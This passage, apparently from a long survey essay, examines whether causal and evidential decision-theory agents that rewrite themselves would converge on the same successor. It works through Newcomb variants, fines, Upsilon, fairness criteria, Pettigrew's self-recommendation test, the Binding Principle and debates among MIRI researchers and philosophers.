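Demski also argues that a learning agent should not have expectations about its acts that it could systematically correct. In a rigged game of matching pennies, the opponent sees the agent's coin before playing, so the agent always gets 0. Under one way of setting up its counterfactuals, a CDT agent believes after each round that the other side of the coin would have won it 1. It can't predict its own choice, so it values each side at 1/2, picks whichever side it least expects to pick, and keeps losing. An EDT agent that understands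 the game values each side at 0. If both could sit out for a payoff of 1/4, the EDT agent would do so and the CDT agent would keep playing. Correcting the CDT agent's expectations would make them match the EDT agent's.

This bears on self-modification because some theorems about stable agents make a similar assumption, that the utility an agent expects from the act it selects equals the utility it expected before it knew which act it would select. The assumption holds if the causal and evidential expectations of each act are equal. It also holds if the agent can predict its own choice, but some situations make that impossible, such as an offer of $100 minus an amount that grows with how strongly the agent expected its own act. Demski adds that differences between the expectations might happen to cancel out. Agreement between CDT and EDT is therefore sufficient for the assumption, but nobody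 has shown that it is necessary.

The main theorem of this kind shows that an agent would not prefer another agent's sequence of acts to its own. It doesn't consider changes to the agent's code, so it doesn't show that the agent would not modify itself. Counterfactual mugging satisfies the theorem's assumptions, yet the agent still has reason to become updateless. Another result does cover self-modification, using a similar assumption, but Demski describes it as very preliminary.

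A more basic limitation, which Demski calls the major caveat, is that experience can correct an agent's expectations only for acts it keeps taking. In Evidential Blackmail, a CDT agent always refuses and an EDT agent always pays. Each can be right about what follows its own act, so neither has mistakes to learn from. Requiring a CDT agent to behave like the limit of agents that occasionally try every act would bring it closer to EDT, but Demski offers no independent reason for the requirement. He thinks updateless reasoning should decide the blackmail case anyway.

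### Values, priors and several fixed points

A LessWrong discussion began with the question of why early AI safety researchers wanted to solve decision theory before anyone built a self-improving AI, when such a system might repair its own decision theory. One participant replied that decision theories are probably more like values than empirical beliefs. On this view, there is no reason to expect all sufficiently intelligent agents to arrive at the same one, and CDT and EDT agents rewrite themselves differently.

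A second participant found this very implausible, and asked whether greater intelligence doesn't reliably lead agents to cooperate with their copies. The reply was that a CDT agent will rewrite itself to cooperate with a copy only if the copy's act is causally downstream of the commitment. The second participant accepted that convergence is incomplete, but compared decision theories to Bayesian priors, which also converge only within classes. For example, two people who disagree about a coin's bias will normally agree after enough tosses, but someone who gave the true bias a probability of zero will never accept it. The second participant guessed that all actual minds would fall into one class, but admitted that nobody has studied the question.

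The comparison with priors fits some of the agents' disagreements. Evidence can bring them to agree on how accurate a predictor is, how recently she scanned them and whether a twin runs their code. Even two CDT agents that rewrote themselves at different times will agree about predictors who first scan them after the later date. But no series of observations would settle the choice between CDT and EDT the way coin tosses bring different priors together. Both kinds of agent already expect one-boxers to leave with more money, so watching more games would only confirm what they both expect.

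The second participant also questioned the comparison with values. Humans, and probably the AI systems they build, have only a partial representation of what they want. Turning it into a full set of preferences takes a lot of reasoning, some of it about decision theory, so whatever makes agents' reasoning converge could also bring their values closer together. This may be true of an agent that is still working out what it wants, but it gives less reason to expect change in an agent whose preferences are settled and whose successor has no reason to rewrite itself.

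Somebody else in the discussion held that decision theory has several fixed points, and that CDT develops into its own peculiar successor and not into functional decision theory. The earlier results support this, since updateless agents with different priors or different kinds of counterfactual can all be stable. It is compatible with convergence within classes. What remains in dispute is how many classes real agents will occupy, and the participants offered guesses about this, not evidence. (They also disagreed about whether to leave such philosophical problems to an AI.)

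### What never becomes downstream

The arguments from uncertainty work only if there is some chance that the rewriting will reach the other player, and an agent can sometimes rule this out, as it can with the twin near Neptune. Waiting doesn't help either when similar agents are in parts of the universe that no signal will ever reach. A CDT agent that is sure of its own location rewrites itself to defect against them, however intelligent it is.

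The simulation argument might still apply, depending on whose payoff the agent cares about. Suppose the agent on Earth thinks there is an even chance that it is part of the distant twin's deliberation, and it cares about the payoff on Earth in either case. Cooperating lowers that payoff by 1 if the agent is on Earth and raises it by 2 if the agent is with the twin. The average gain is 0.5, so the agent cooperates. If it cares only about the payoff of whichever player it turns out to be, defecting is better by 1 in both cases. Two selfish twins can therefore defect even when they are quite unsure which of them is which.

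If the twins' random draws were independent, self-knowledge would also make the successors agree, but it would do so by making the EDT agent defect as well. Each twin would then get about 1, while a pair of LDT agents would get 2 each.

An agent's similarity to others can come from causes that predate its rewrite even when those others are nearby. Suppose a woman rewrites herself at 20 and votes at 40, along with thousands of people who had the same upbringing and reason much as she does. If she started with CDT, her successor will not treat their votes as depending on her policy, because the resemblance came from their childhoods. If she started with EDT and regarded her choice at 20 as evidence about how they would reason, her successor will take that correlation into account. The two successors will differ for as long as the resemblance lasts.

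How much the difference between the successors matters depends on what the agent cares about and whom it meets. If all 19 copies in Oesterheld's game are beyond causal reach, an EDT agent that expects them to match its choice will rewrite itself to cooperate and expect $38,000. A CDT agent will rewrite itself to defect, and if it expects its copies to do the same, it will expect $5,000. It can accept that a group of evidential successors would each receive $33,000 more and still see no reason to change, because rewriting itself would not cause the other 19 to cooperate.

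## The view that the successor depends on the problems expected

Most of the calculations so far were about what each kind of agent would install if it faced a single given problem. A real agent has to choose one procedure for everything it might meet, and a procedure that does well in one series of problems may do badly in another. Some people conclude that neither CDT nor EDT has one fixed successor, because what an agent would install depends on the problems it expects.

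### Choosing a rule for a whole sequence

In a passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms calls a sequence of decision problems a "world", and the choice of a rule for dealing with all of them the "world decision problem". This choice is itself a decision, so the agent can apply its present rule to it. Depending on the world, the present rule will recommend either itself or a rule that conflicts with it.

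Newcomb's problem played five times in a row shows how this can happen. Suppose the predictor, going only by reputation, fills the opaque box in the first round and then whenever the agent took one box in the round before. A CDT agent takes one box in each of the first four rounds, because giving up $1,000 causes the next box to be full, and takes both in the last, finishing with $5,001,000. A policy of always taking one box would earn $1,000 less, so the agent has no reason to install it.

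Now suppose the predictor foresees the agent's reasoning and never errs. Yudkowsky points out that this predictor knows a CDT agent will take both boxes in the fifth round whatever it did earlier. The agent therefore gains nothing by taking only one box in the fourth round, and the same argument applies to each earlier round. It takes both boxes every time and finishes with $5,000. If it could rewrite itself before the series, it would make itself take one box in every round and expect $5,000,000.

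Yudkowsky says he has never seen a formal framework for comparing decision algorithms in the abstract, so one can formally show that an agent would want a different algorithm only by specifying the problems it faces. Soares and Fallenstein likewise ask which approach CDT ranks best "given an environment". Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes comparing theories for agents with limited time by fixing a set of problems and taking a weighted average of how well each theory does on them. An agent choosing its own successor sets the weights according to the problems it expects to face.

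### A definite algorithm, or almost anything

The AI researcher Michael Cohen and Yudkowsky argued about this online in 2018, during a dispute over whether other agents could out-bargain a causal successor. Cohen doubted that "Son-of-CDT" was well defined. Yudkowsky replied that it is a particular algorithm, that CDT agents should build it "in a pretty convergent way", and that it is as well defined as CDT itself. Cohen answered that the successor "could be literally anything" because it depends on empirical facts, such as which adversaries are likely to exist.

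Cohen explained the reasoning more fully the following year. If an agent's code can affect the world only through the acts it produces, nobody can do better than to write a CDT agent. If the code has other effects, the best code depends on the details of the world and usually has no simple form. For example, some agents might have vendettas against particular programs, and a CDT agent would take that into account when choosing a successor.

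Yudkowsky and Cohen disagree partly because Yudkowsky is describing the instruction the successor follows and Cohen is describing its behaviour, and each is right about that part. "Do whatever a causal calculation made at time t ranks best" is a definite instruction, and a CDT agent can install it without knowing which problems it will face. But the calculation uses the agent's beliefs at t, so two CDT agents could install the same instruction, supply it with different probabilities, and behave differently from then on.

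The vendettas are a more serious problem for Yudkowsky. If someone punishes agents for containing that instruction, a CDT agent may do better to install something else. So his claim of convergence depends on the earlier assumption that other people respond only to what the code does.

### When the odds matter

An agent's forecast matters less than one might expect if its problems are separate. Suppose it will meet problem i with probability pᵢ and will recognise the problem when it arrives. Let πᵢ be what policy π prescribes there, and suppose the payoff vᵢ depends on nothing else about the policy. The score of π is then

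Σ pᵢ × vᵢ(πᵢ)

The agent gets the highest total by choosing the best response to each problem separately. As long as pᵢ is above zero, its size doesn't affect that choice. An agent that is nearly certain it will face Newcomb's problem will install the same response to it as an agent that gives it a one in a million chance, if they agree on how the problem works.

The odds do matter when a single choice affects the payoff in several problems. Suppose a CDT agent thinks it will meet a downstream Newcomb problem with probability λ. The predictor never errs, so a one-boxing policy gains $999,000 over keeping CDT. With probability μ the agent will meet someone who fines any rewritten agent $500,000, whatever the rewriting was for. The expected gain from rewriting is

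λ × $999,000 − μ × $500,000

The agent therefore rewrites itself only if λ is more than about half of μ. If both are 10%, it expects to gain $49,900 by rewriting itself, so it does. If λ is 10% and μ is 30%, it expects rewriting to lose it $50,100, so it keeps CDT and will take both boxes if the predictor comes.

An EDT agent already takes one box in this problem. Rewriting would gain it nothing and would expose it to the fine, so it will not rewrite itself if μ is above zero. It will make the same choice as the first CDT agent, while the second will take both boxes.

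The result changes if the fine falls on any agent who would take one box, whether or not it has rewritten itself. Suppose the person who imposes the fine reads the agent's code after the modification time. CDT and EDT agents then calculate the same advantage for one-boxing over two-boxing, again λ × $999,000 − μ × $500,000. If both probabilities are 10%, both agents settle on one-boxing. If μ rises to 30%, both settle on two-boxing, which requires the EDT agent to rewrite itself.

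If only rewriting is fined, a CDT agent may be able to avoid the fine by signing the kind of contract described earlier. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, signing costs $300,000 and commits the agent to paying $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Taking one box is then $1,000 better even by causal reasoning, so the predictor fills the box and the agent ends up with $700,000. If the agent can wait to sign until it knows that the predictor is coming, the contract has an expected cost of λ × $300,000, compared with μ × $500,000 for rewriting. The agent prefers the contract if μ is more than 0.6 times λ, as it is in both forecasts above.

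The agent might also gain by waiting for better information. Suppose there is no contract, at most one of the two people will turn up, and the agent will find out within a week which one, if either. Let w be the chance that the predictor, if coming, scans the agent before the agent finds out. Waiting is worth (1 − w) × λ × $999,000. If λ and μ are both 10%, waiting is better than rewriting at once when w is below about 50%. Two CDT agents with the same odds could therefore rewrite themselves at different times if one expects an earlier scan.

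### Agents that choose alphabetically

Other people might reward an agent for its method of choosing. In Yudkowsky's milder version of the threat to the agent's daughter, an opaque box A holds a million dollars if and only if the predictor believes the agent will choose between the boxes by alphabetical order. In Arbital's version, a being called Upsilon fills the box only for agents that prefer "one-boxing" to "two-boxing" because it comes first alphabetically. An EDT or LDT agent that takes one box for its usual reasons gets nothing.

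A CDT agent, an EDT agent and an LDT agent will all install alphabetical choosing for this problem if they can rewrite themselves before Upsilon examines them. None of them would have used this procedure otherwise.

An agent that rewrites itself to handle one problem need not change how it makes other decisions. Yudkowsky's agent adds an exception that covers one choice between two labelled boxes during a single hour in 2109. If the predictor required alphabetical choosing everywhere, the agent would have to weigh the $1 million prize against the harm to its other decisions. With a 1% chance of meeting such a predictor, the prize is worth $10,000 in expectation, so the agent would agree only if it expected to lose less than that by choosing alphabetically in everything else.

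The change would also be hard to undo. Yudkowsky notes that no decision theory has a name that comes before "alphabetical", so an agent that always chooses alphabetically will choose to stay as it is. If such predictors turned out not to exist, the successor would keep choosing alphabetically. Arbital uses the example to argue that a decision theory can be simple and stable without being good.

### Which problems count as fair

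Many decision theorists would say that Upsilon is unfair and that we can't use it to judge the merits of any theory. They need to exclude some problems in this way if they judge theories by results. As *On Functional Decision Theory* explains, supporters of FDT think we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent, and almost any behaviour is good for an agent if somebody rewards it enough.

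Greene counts a problem as evidence about a decision theory only if it is "theory-extensional", meaning that its rewards and punishments make no essential reference to the theory the agent uses. So a demon who kills everyone who uses CDT does not provide evidence against CDT. Greene compares this to a trial of a flu treatment in which somebody poisons only the patients who receive the treatment. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional because the predictor responds to the predicted choice, not the reason for it.

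Yudkowsky defines two classes of problem. In an "action-determined" problem, the payoff depends only on the acts the agent actually performs. No agent can do better than a CDT agent in these problems, so a CDT agent that expects only these has no reason to rewrite itself. Cohen holds the same view. In a "decision-determined" problem, the payoff may also depend on what sort of decision the agent is going to make. Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who works out the payoff of each sort of decision in such a problem and makes the one with the highest. By construction, no agent can systematically do better than Gloria in problems whose workings she fully knows.

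It can look as though each side has defined fairness to suit its own theory, and Arbital in fact suggests identifying a decision theory with the problems it treats as fair:

| Approach | A problem is fair if the payoff depends only on |
|---|---|
| CDT | the agent's physical acts |
| Greene's causal test | how the agent chooses, when adopting a theory could still affect any prediction |
| FDT | how the agent is disposed to behave in any situation |
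| Proof-based versions of LDT | how it behaves and what others can prove about this |

Greene's test excludes cases in which the predictor acted before the agent was born. Greene argues that someone studying such a case would be evaluating a process for producing agents rather than the agents' choices.

Yudkowsky argues for the wider class, decision-determined problems, without assuming his own theory. Anyone can redescribe an action-determined problem as a decision-determined one, but not the reverse, and people in real life respond to what they expect others to do. The driver in Parfit's desert wants only to be paid and has no prejudice against any method of reasoning.

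But real cases don't fit the wider class exactly. Yudkowsky concedes that some people may blush more readily than others because of how they reason, and that some wrongly believe themselves trustworthy. The driver's response to these people depends on more than what they will do. Even Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem falls outside the class, because the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if he expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin.

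People with different theories can also disagree about whether a problem is fair. In Arbital's example, a being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the LDT algorithm's output were to pick up a certain $20 bill, but it has no such policy towards CDT. A CDT agent thinks the past is settled and anyone who picks up the bill gains $20, so it sees nothing unfair. An LDT agent thinks whether the bombing happened depends on its output, so it considers the problem unfair because it singles out its algorithm.

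Greene suspects that no theory does best in every admissible problem. The fine for one-boxers supports this, because it depends only on behaviour and passes Greene's test. Always taking one box does well if the predictor comes and badly if the person imposing the fine comes. Yudkowsky's definition excludes the fine if the agent never faces the boxes, because under it a payoff can depend only on decisions the agent actually faces.

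These restrictions are standards for judging theories, so none of them settles what agents will turn themselves into. An agent that expects to meet Upsilon will prepare for her whether or not her problem is fair. Yudkowsky agrees that an agent should switch to choosing alphabetically to save its species, and he would think less of one that refused. Cohen doubts the value of research that treats unfair problems as if they did not exist.

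### Patches and general rules

An agent that foresees a particular problem can add an exception for it without changing the rest of its procedure. Meacham calls such a commitment a partial strategy because it assigns acts to only some decision problems. If one CDT agent prepares only for predictors and another only for future copies of itself, they will have different successors because they expected different problems, even though each would have welcomed the other's exception.

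Greene finds a similar weakness in the philosopher Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser", who sticks to her earlier plans. If nobody warns her about the predictor, she has no plan to stick to and takes both boxes. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed that an agent do whatever the best plan at some earlier time called for, whether or not she made that plan. Greene replies that Gauthier doesn't say which earlier time, and that the best plan changes once the prediction has been made.

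A general rule can cover problems the agent has not foreseen. Yudkowsky imagines Reena, a causal agent who can make binding resolutions. She knows that a problem involving predictions is coming but not which one, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. If such problems might arise without warning, she makes the same resolution for all of them, and Yudkowsky concludes that she turns herself entirely into Gloria. That conclusion is too strong if some predictors examined her before she made the resolution. But Reena doesn't need a list of future problems, and according to Arbital, neither does the causal successor.

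The choice between a patch and a general rule depends on how likely unforeseen problems are and how much the rule costs. Suppose an agent has already written a patch for Newcomb's problem. It thinks there is a 2% chance of meeting some other downstream problem it has not thought of, where a general rule would gain it $50,000 on average. The general rule is then worth an extra $1,000, so the agent installs it unless the added computation and the risk of programming errors would cost more than that.

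Yudkowsky sees no obvious drawback to a general rule, because it gives the same answers as CDT wherever predictions play no part. He therefore thinks no predictor is too weak to matter. Even one who does only 0.0001 better than chance changes the expected utilities, and an agent dividing a sum of money would divide it slightly differently. He accepts that some predictors would be too weak to matter if the rule did have a drawback. It probably would have one for an agent with limited computing power, which might then ignore weak predictors and write patches for the few that mattered.

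An agent still needs probabilities to apply a general rule. Greene illustrates this with the causal version of Meacham's cohesive rule, under which an agent ranks strategies by its initial credences. Before it has any evidence, the agent doesn't know whether the prediction has been made. If the predictor is nearly perfect, a one-boxing strategy is better only if the agent's initial probability that the prediction is still to come is above about 0.001. Greene thinks probabilities of this kind may be vague or impossible to specify. Two causal agents could therefore adopt the same general rule, and one could take one box while the other takes both, because they started with different probabilities.

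### One theory with two forecasts, or two theories with one

Agents' forecasts can make more difference than their theories, measured by how much each agent would expect to lose by installing the other's policy. With the fine for one-boxers, two CDT agents might both put λ at 10%, while the first puts μ at 10% and the second puts it at 30%. The first would expect to lose $49,900 by switching to two-boxing, and the second $50,100 by switching to one-boxing. An EDT agent with the same forecasts as either of them would install the same policy as that CDT agent, so neither would lose anything by swapping.

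The opposite happens if there is no fine and the predictor scanned the agents before they could rewrite themselves and correctly foresaw what they would do. Suppose a CDT agent and an EDT agent each think there is a 10% chance of meeting her. The EDT agent would expect to lose $99,900 by installing two-boxing, while the CDT agent would expect to lose only $100 by installing one-boxing, so they disagree about both what to do and how much is at stake. If the chance of meeting her were 1%, both losses would be a tenth as large but neither agent would change its policy, so two EDT agents with these different forecasts would install the same successor.

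The table compares the policies in several cases, assuming that the forecasts differ only in how likely each problem is:

| What the agents expect | One theory, two forecasts | Two theories, one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Separate problems, every prediction still to come | same policy | same policy |
| A million or a fine for one-boxers, both downstream | can differ | same policy |
| Separate problems, some predictions made but unseen | same policy | can differ |
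| Prediction still to come, a fine for any rewriting | can differ for CDT, not for EDT | can differ |

The problems an agent expects therefore affect its choice of successor most when one policy has to handle problems that call for different actions. The agent's current decision theory matters most when someone has already made a prediction that the agent has not seen.

Differences in forecasts are also easier to resolve. If the two CDT agents could share their evidence before rewriting themselves, they might agree about μ and install the same policy. If they learned only afterwards that nobody was imposing fines, the agent that had expected them could still take one box when facing later predictors, provided its policy allowed for this discovery. But it could not recover the million from a predictor who had already read its code and left the box empty.

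## The view that a theory should be revised by argument, not by what it pays to become

A CDT agent that rewrites itself on Monday to take one box from Wednesday's predictor in Newcomb's problem still thinks that somebody standing in front of the boxes gains $1,000 by taking both. This is instrumental self-modification, in which an agent changes its procedure because it expects, by its present theory, to do better as a result. People who study decision theory usually change their views through philosophical revision, in which they come to think, because of an argument, that their old theory was mistaken, and adopt a different one whether or not anybody will reward them for it.

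An agent that changes its decision theory for instrumental reasons can end up acting differently from one that is persuaded by argument. Suppose a predictor scans two CDT agents on Sunday, both change on Monday, and she offers each of them the boxes on Friday. The first rewrites itself on causal grounds, so its successor takes both boxes. The second reads a defence of LDT, finds it convincing, and takes only the opaque box. Someone who thinks one decision theory is correct may therefore accept that agents who rewrite themselves for instrumental reasons end up with different theories, and still expect agents who reason well to agree.

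### What rewriting protects

Soares and Fallenstein define an agent's optimization target as its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Two agents who care only about money have different targets if only one of them holds the contents of the boxes fixed when it imagines choosing differently. Soares and Fallenstein use this definition to answer the objection that programmers needn't study decision theory because an intelligent system could repair its own. They reply that such a system has reason to get better at hitting its present target, but by default has no reason to adopt a different one.

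An agent uses its present target to compare possible successors. A successor with a different target will sometimes pick a policy that the present target ranks below the best one, and can never pick a policy that it ranks higher. By the present target, then, changing targets can't do better than keeping the same one, unless other people respond to the target itself. Correcting an arithmetic mistake is different because it helps the agent hit the target it already has.

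An agent that applied its decision theory to everything would also use it to decide whether to listen to arguments. For example, a CDT agent might be offered a lecture that would turn it into an LDT agent. If a 99% accurate predictor will scan the agent after the lecture, attending is worth as much as installing a one-boxing successor, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it. If the predictor has already scanned it, the agent would pay up to $1,000 to avoid the lecture. Both amounts would be the same whether the lecturer's arguments were good or bad.

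An agent can therefore revise its theory by philosophical argument only if it can judge arguments in some way that its present theory doesn't control. People seem to have this ability, since they sometimes accept conclusions they would have preferred not to reach. An idealised expected utility maximiser has it only if somebody builds it in.

### Rational irrationality

Many defenders of CDT think that the benefit an agent gets from rewriting itself is not evidence about which theory is correct. A well-known case in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports them. An armed man breaks into your house and threatens to kill your children one by one unless you open the safe. If you open it, he will probably kill all of you anyway, so that nobody can identify him. You take a drug that makes you thoroughly irrational for a short time. Threats no longer affect you, so the man has nothing to gain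 by making them. Taking the drug was rational, even though what you do under its influence is irrational. Parfit uses the case against Gauthier's idea that if it is rational to give yourself a disposition and keep it, it must also be rational to act on it.

Gibbard, Harper and Joyce all treat Newcomb's problem as a case that rewards people for being irrational. Soares and Fallenstein credit Simon Burgess with explaining that causal decision theory recommends paying for the chance to precommit. A causal theorist can accept this and still say that taking both boxes is rational when the time comes to choose.

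According to Schwarz in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, if you committed yourself beforehand, your later self on Friday is an automaton that carries out the plan. It takes one box without deciding to, so a rational agent can end up taking one box even though nobody can rationally decide to do so. This description suits an agent that has physically removed its other options, but it suits a causal successor less well, because the successor may have to find out when the predictor scanned it and choose accordingly, which looks much like deciding.

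*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026) makes a similar division, meant to win over people who find LDT's advice absurd. It proposes a "great commitment", made now, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to. Decision theory would then study which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" would study what the great commitment covers.

The post tests this on a version of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. A long-dead predictor has left you two boxes, and you must take one. If you take the right-hand box, it will cover your living room in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The predictor put a live bomb in the left-hand box if he predicted that you would take the right-hand one on seeing the bomb, and otherwise left it empty. You can see the bomb in the left-hand box. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.

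Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box, even though you will burn to death. Judged in advance, that policy is good unless dying is more than 10²⁴ times as bad as cleaning, because it spares you the cleaning at a one in 10²⁴ risk of death. According to the post, someone who had made the great commitment would indeed take the bomb, but out of loyalty to an earlier self. This explanation doesn't require anyone to believe that the choice is rational or that it alters the past.

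This may well make the advice easier to accept, but it settles only part of the dispute. According to the post, the commitment concerns updating, and the choice between causal and evidential reasoning is a separate matter. A CDT agent and an EDT agent could both make the great commitment and still disagree about whether it requires them to cooperate with a distant twin.

Schwarz also doubts the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's recommendation that we all bind ourselves in advance to take one box. In a problem Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, the transparent box holds $1,000 as before, but the demon puts $1 million in the opaque box only if she finds that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody takes both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, so people disposed to take one box in the original problem leave with $1,000, and people disposed to take both leave with $1,001,000.

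As with the fine for one-boxers, which disposition earns more depends on how likely each game is. If neither predictor errs, a disposition to take one box in the original game is worth having only if that game is at least slightly more likely than the Revenge game. A reader objected that people often decide whether to trust us by judging our character, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people also care about integrity and reputation, so everyday cases may not have the payoffs of Newcomb's problem. The reader is probably right about which game is more common. But if a choice is rational only because it pays to be disposed to make it, taking one box would become irrational in a world with enough vengeful demons. A causal theorist can fairly ask why the number of demons should matter to someone who faces only the original game.

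### Whether a correct theory can advise against itself

Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, argues that no self-undermining theory, meaning one that fails to recommend itself, can be correct. If a theory is correct, the options it permits are exactly the rational ones. So if a correct theory forbade its own use, using it would be irrational, which he thinks cannot be true. He sets aside theories that are too complicated to follow by assuming that the agent always manages to pick an option its theory permits.

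Pettigrew also reaches the test by criticising a more familiar kind of argument, such as the one against maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. An agent first chooses between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains and nothing otherwise. It then chooses between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. Maximin takes the certain 1 both times, for a total of 2, although the two bets together guarantee 3. Critics treat this as a refutation. Pettigrew answers that a rule may do badly in one sequence and make up for it elsewhere. We have to weigh the good cases against the bad ones, and a decision theory is meant to tell us how. He concludes that, to avoid begging the question against a theory, we should use that theory to do the weighing.

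In his main version of the test, an agent knows that it will choose between two options in a world that is in one of two states. It doesn't know what the options will be worth, only that each utility will lie between 0 and 1. It then asks its present theory which theory to use. Standard expected utility theory passes whatever problems the agent expects. It picks the option with the highest expected utility in each problem, so no other rule can have a higher average. Many of its rivals do worse:

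| Theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | Recommends itself |
| Risk-weighted expected utility | Fails for every cautious or adventurous attitude in the main calculations |
| Rules for agents with a range of probabilities | Five of the six fail for at least some ranges |
| Maximin and similar rules that use no probabilities | Recommend themselves |

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory adjusts the probabilities before averaging. For example, a cautious agent might square the probability of doing better than the worst outcome. It then values an even chance of 3 or nothing at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, and prefers 1 for certain. Pettigrew finds that when this agent chooses an attitude to risk for its future decisions, it favours several less cautious than its own.

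The sixth rule for ranges passes because it tells the agent to use the midpoint of its range, which makes it a form of expected utility theory. Maximin passes trivially, because every theory might face a problem in which both options are worth nothing, so all theories have the same worst case. A theory that permitted everything would also pass, and Pettigrew claims only that failing the test rules a theory out.

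His proof for expected utility theory assumes that the state of the world is independent of what the agent chooses. Newcomb's problem violates this assumption, and he leaves CDT and EDT for future work. Whether CDT recommends itself again seems to depend on when the prediction is made. If the predictor has finished before the agent picks a theory, a causal agent assigns the same probability to the million being in the box whichever theory it picks, so the proof carries over and CDT recommends itself. If the predictor will read the theory the agent picks, that probability depends on the pick, and CDT recommends a different theory. EDT fails to recommend itself in cases such as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes.

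By Pettigrew's argument, neither CDT nor EDT could be correct. But a causal theorist can reject the premise that it is never irrational to use the correct theory. In Pettigrew's test, a theory affects the agent's fortunes only through the options it selects, whereas in Parfit's case and Newcomb's problem, other people also react to the kind of agent one is. That reaction can count as one more effect of following a theory, so even a correct theory can imply that the agent should stop following it. This defense does not work for risk-weighted theory, because it fails when nobody is reading the agent's mind. The test therefore seems to be stronger evidence against risk-weighted theory than against CDT.

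### Agents who cannot bind themselves

One can also excuse a theory that fails to recommend itself by blaming the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne say that Eve, who accepts every piece of Satan's apple, ends up badly off only because she cannot commit herself to stopping. Meacham calls the general form of this excuse the Binding Principle: a bad result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

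Binding here means having extra acts available, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some complete strategy would have produced. This is different from willpower, because a CDT agent who plans only what CDT will permit at each step reaches the same outcome whether strong-willed or weak-willed.

The principle would excuse a great deal, including EDT's losses on the baseball games and CDT's behaviour in a case that Gibbard and Harper made famous. In that case, Death has an appointment with a man tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus, and has already written down the city using a very reliable prediction of where the man will go. The more the man expects to go to Aleppo, the better CDT rates Damascus, and vice versa.

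In a longer version by Reed Richter, the man starts halfway between the cities, an hour from each, with five hours until nightfall, when jackals will eat him if he is still in the desert. He sets out for one city, begins to suspect that Death is waiting there, and turns round. Under CDT he walks back and forth for four hours, tired and thirsty, and then hurries to whichever city is nearer. If he could bind himself to a choice, he would pick a city and walk to it.

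If causal theorists excuse CDT agents' losses because the agents could have bound themselves in time, they can't object to EDT with examples in which EDT agents end up poorer than CDT agents, because those EDT agents could have bound themselves too. The excuse also doesn't cover CDT agents' losses to a predictor who acted before they were born.

Meacham rejects the principle. He argues that adding binding acts to a problem makes it a different problem, so to say that the man would have been fine if he could bind himself is only to say that he would have been fine in another situation. Meacham compares this to a defence of CDT that relies on randomising. If the man has a coin whose fall Death cannot predict, he can use it to choose the city and survive half the time, and his indecision tends to disappear. Such a coin would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody ignores a theory's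 bad advice to ordinary people because omniscient people would avoid the trouble.

He does accept the weaker principle that a bad result doesn't count against any particular decision theory if no theory could avoid it without binding. That doesn't help CDT or EDT here, because his own cohesive rule avoids these results without binding. Schwarz has more sympathy for the original defence and suggests that an ideally rational agent may need to be able both to bind itself and to randomise.

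Meacham's objection applies equally to self-modification. An agent that can rewrite itself escapes some of CDT's bad results, but CDT still gives the same advice to an agent that cannot. Meacham nevertheless allows that CDT or EDT might be the most plausible theory overall, since these results are demerits to weigh against others. He treats a theory's failure to recommend itself as one consideration in an argument about which theory to believe, whereas a self-modifying agent would treat it as a reason to rewrite itself.

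### Whether argument would produce agreement

Philosophers have revised these theories by argument for decades without settling on one. Several tried to repair CDT and EDT by letting the agent reconsider after learning what it was about to do, but Soares and Fallenstein judge most of the results unsatisfactory. Clifton and a co-author argue that pragmatic principles, such as avoiding any course of action certain to turn out worse than another, give little guidance about which norms to accept.

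Even people who share most of their assumptions disagree. In the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discuss the subject with two philosophers from the funder Open Philanthropy. One of the researchers, Scott Garrabrant, divides it into three questions:

- Should an agent think of itself as a physical object or as an algorithm?
- Should it evaluate its options causally or evidentially?
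- Should it be updateless?

Demski reports that almost everyone who has thought hard about the first question agrees that you control the policy of any agent that resembles you closely enough. He says the other two are still debated, and he has sometimes thought that updatelessness is doomed. Garrabrant is inclined to think that updateless EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but adds that pretending to be one can be catastrophic for a real agent. Rob Bensinger, who published the conversation, reports Soares's recollection that Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory partly because he prefers an evidential treatment of counterfactuals.

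This is some evidence of convergence, since the group has largely settled one of the three questions, but it is weak because the members learned the subject from one another. Garrabrant thinks most academic decision theorists have never really considered the view that they are algorithms, so further discussion may end their disagreement with the group, or they may consider the view and reject it.

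Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggests why it is hard to tell whether a philosophical answer is final. He compares philosophy to a computer that may change its output any number of times. It solves a problem if it eventually prints the right answer and never changes it again, but nobody watching can know that this has happened. A proof can end a mathematical dispute, but perhaps no fixed number of rounds of debate would settle every philosophical question.

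If that is right, two agents might be moving toward the same theory through argument and still disagree when they rewrite themselves. It then matters a good deal whether an agent rewrites itself before or after it finishes revising its theory. A CDT agent that rewrites itself first installs a successor that ranks policies by the target the agent had at that moment, and the successor has reason to avoid any argument that would lead it to rank them differently. If the agent had finished revising its theory first, it might have had a different target to protect.

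### Whether to leave the question to an AI

Dai therefore thinks that an advanced AI should ideally work out decision theory for itself by doing good philosophy, not by calculating with whatever theory it starts with. Any theory that people write down may have a flaw, and nobody has a definition of a flaw to check it against. He would prefer to use superhuman amounts of computation to look for such flaws before using it to apply any particular theory. He compares this to factoring a large number, where it is easier to look for an algorithm than to do the work by hand. He also guesses that humans are better placed to improve their way of doing philosophy than their decision theory, because they might reach good methods of argument by using the ones they have now, but clearly would not reach a good decision theory by following their present habits of decision.

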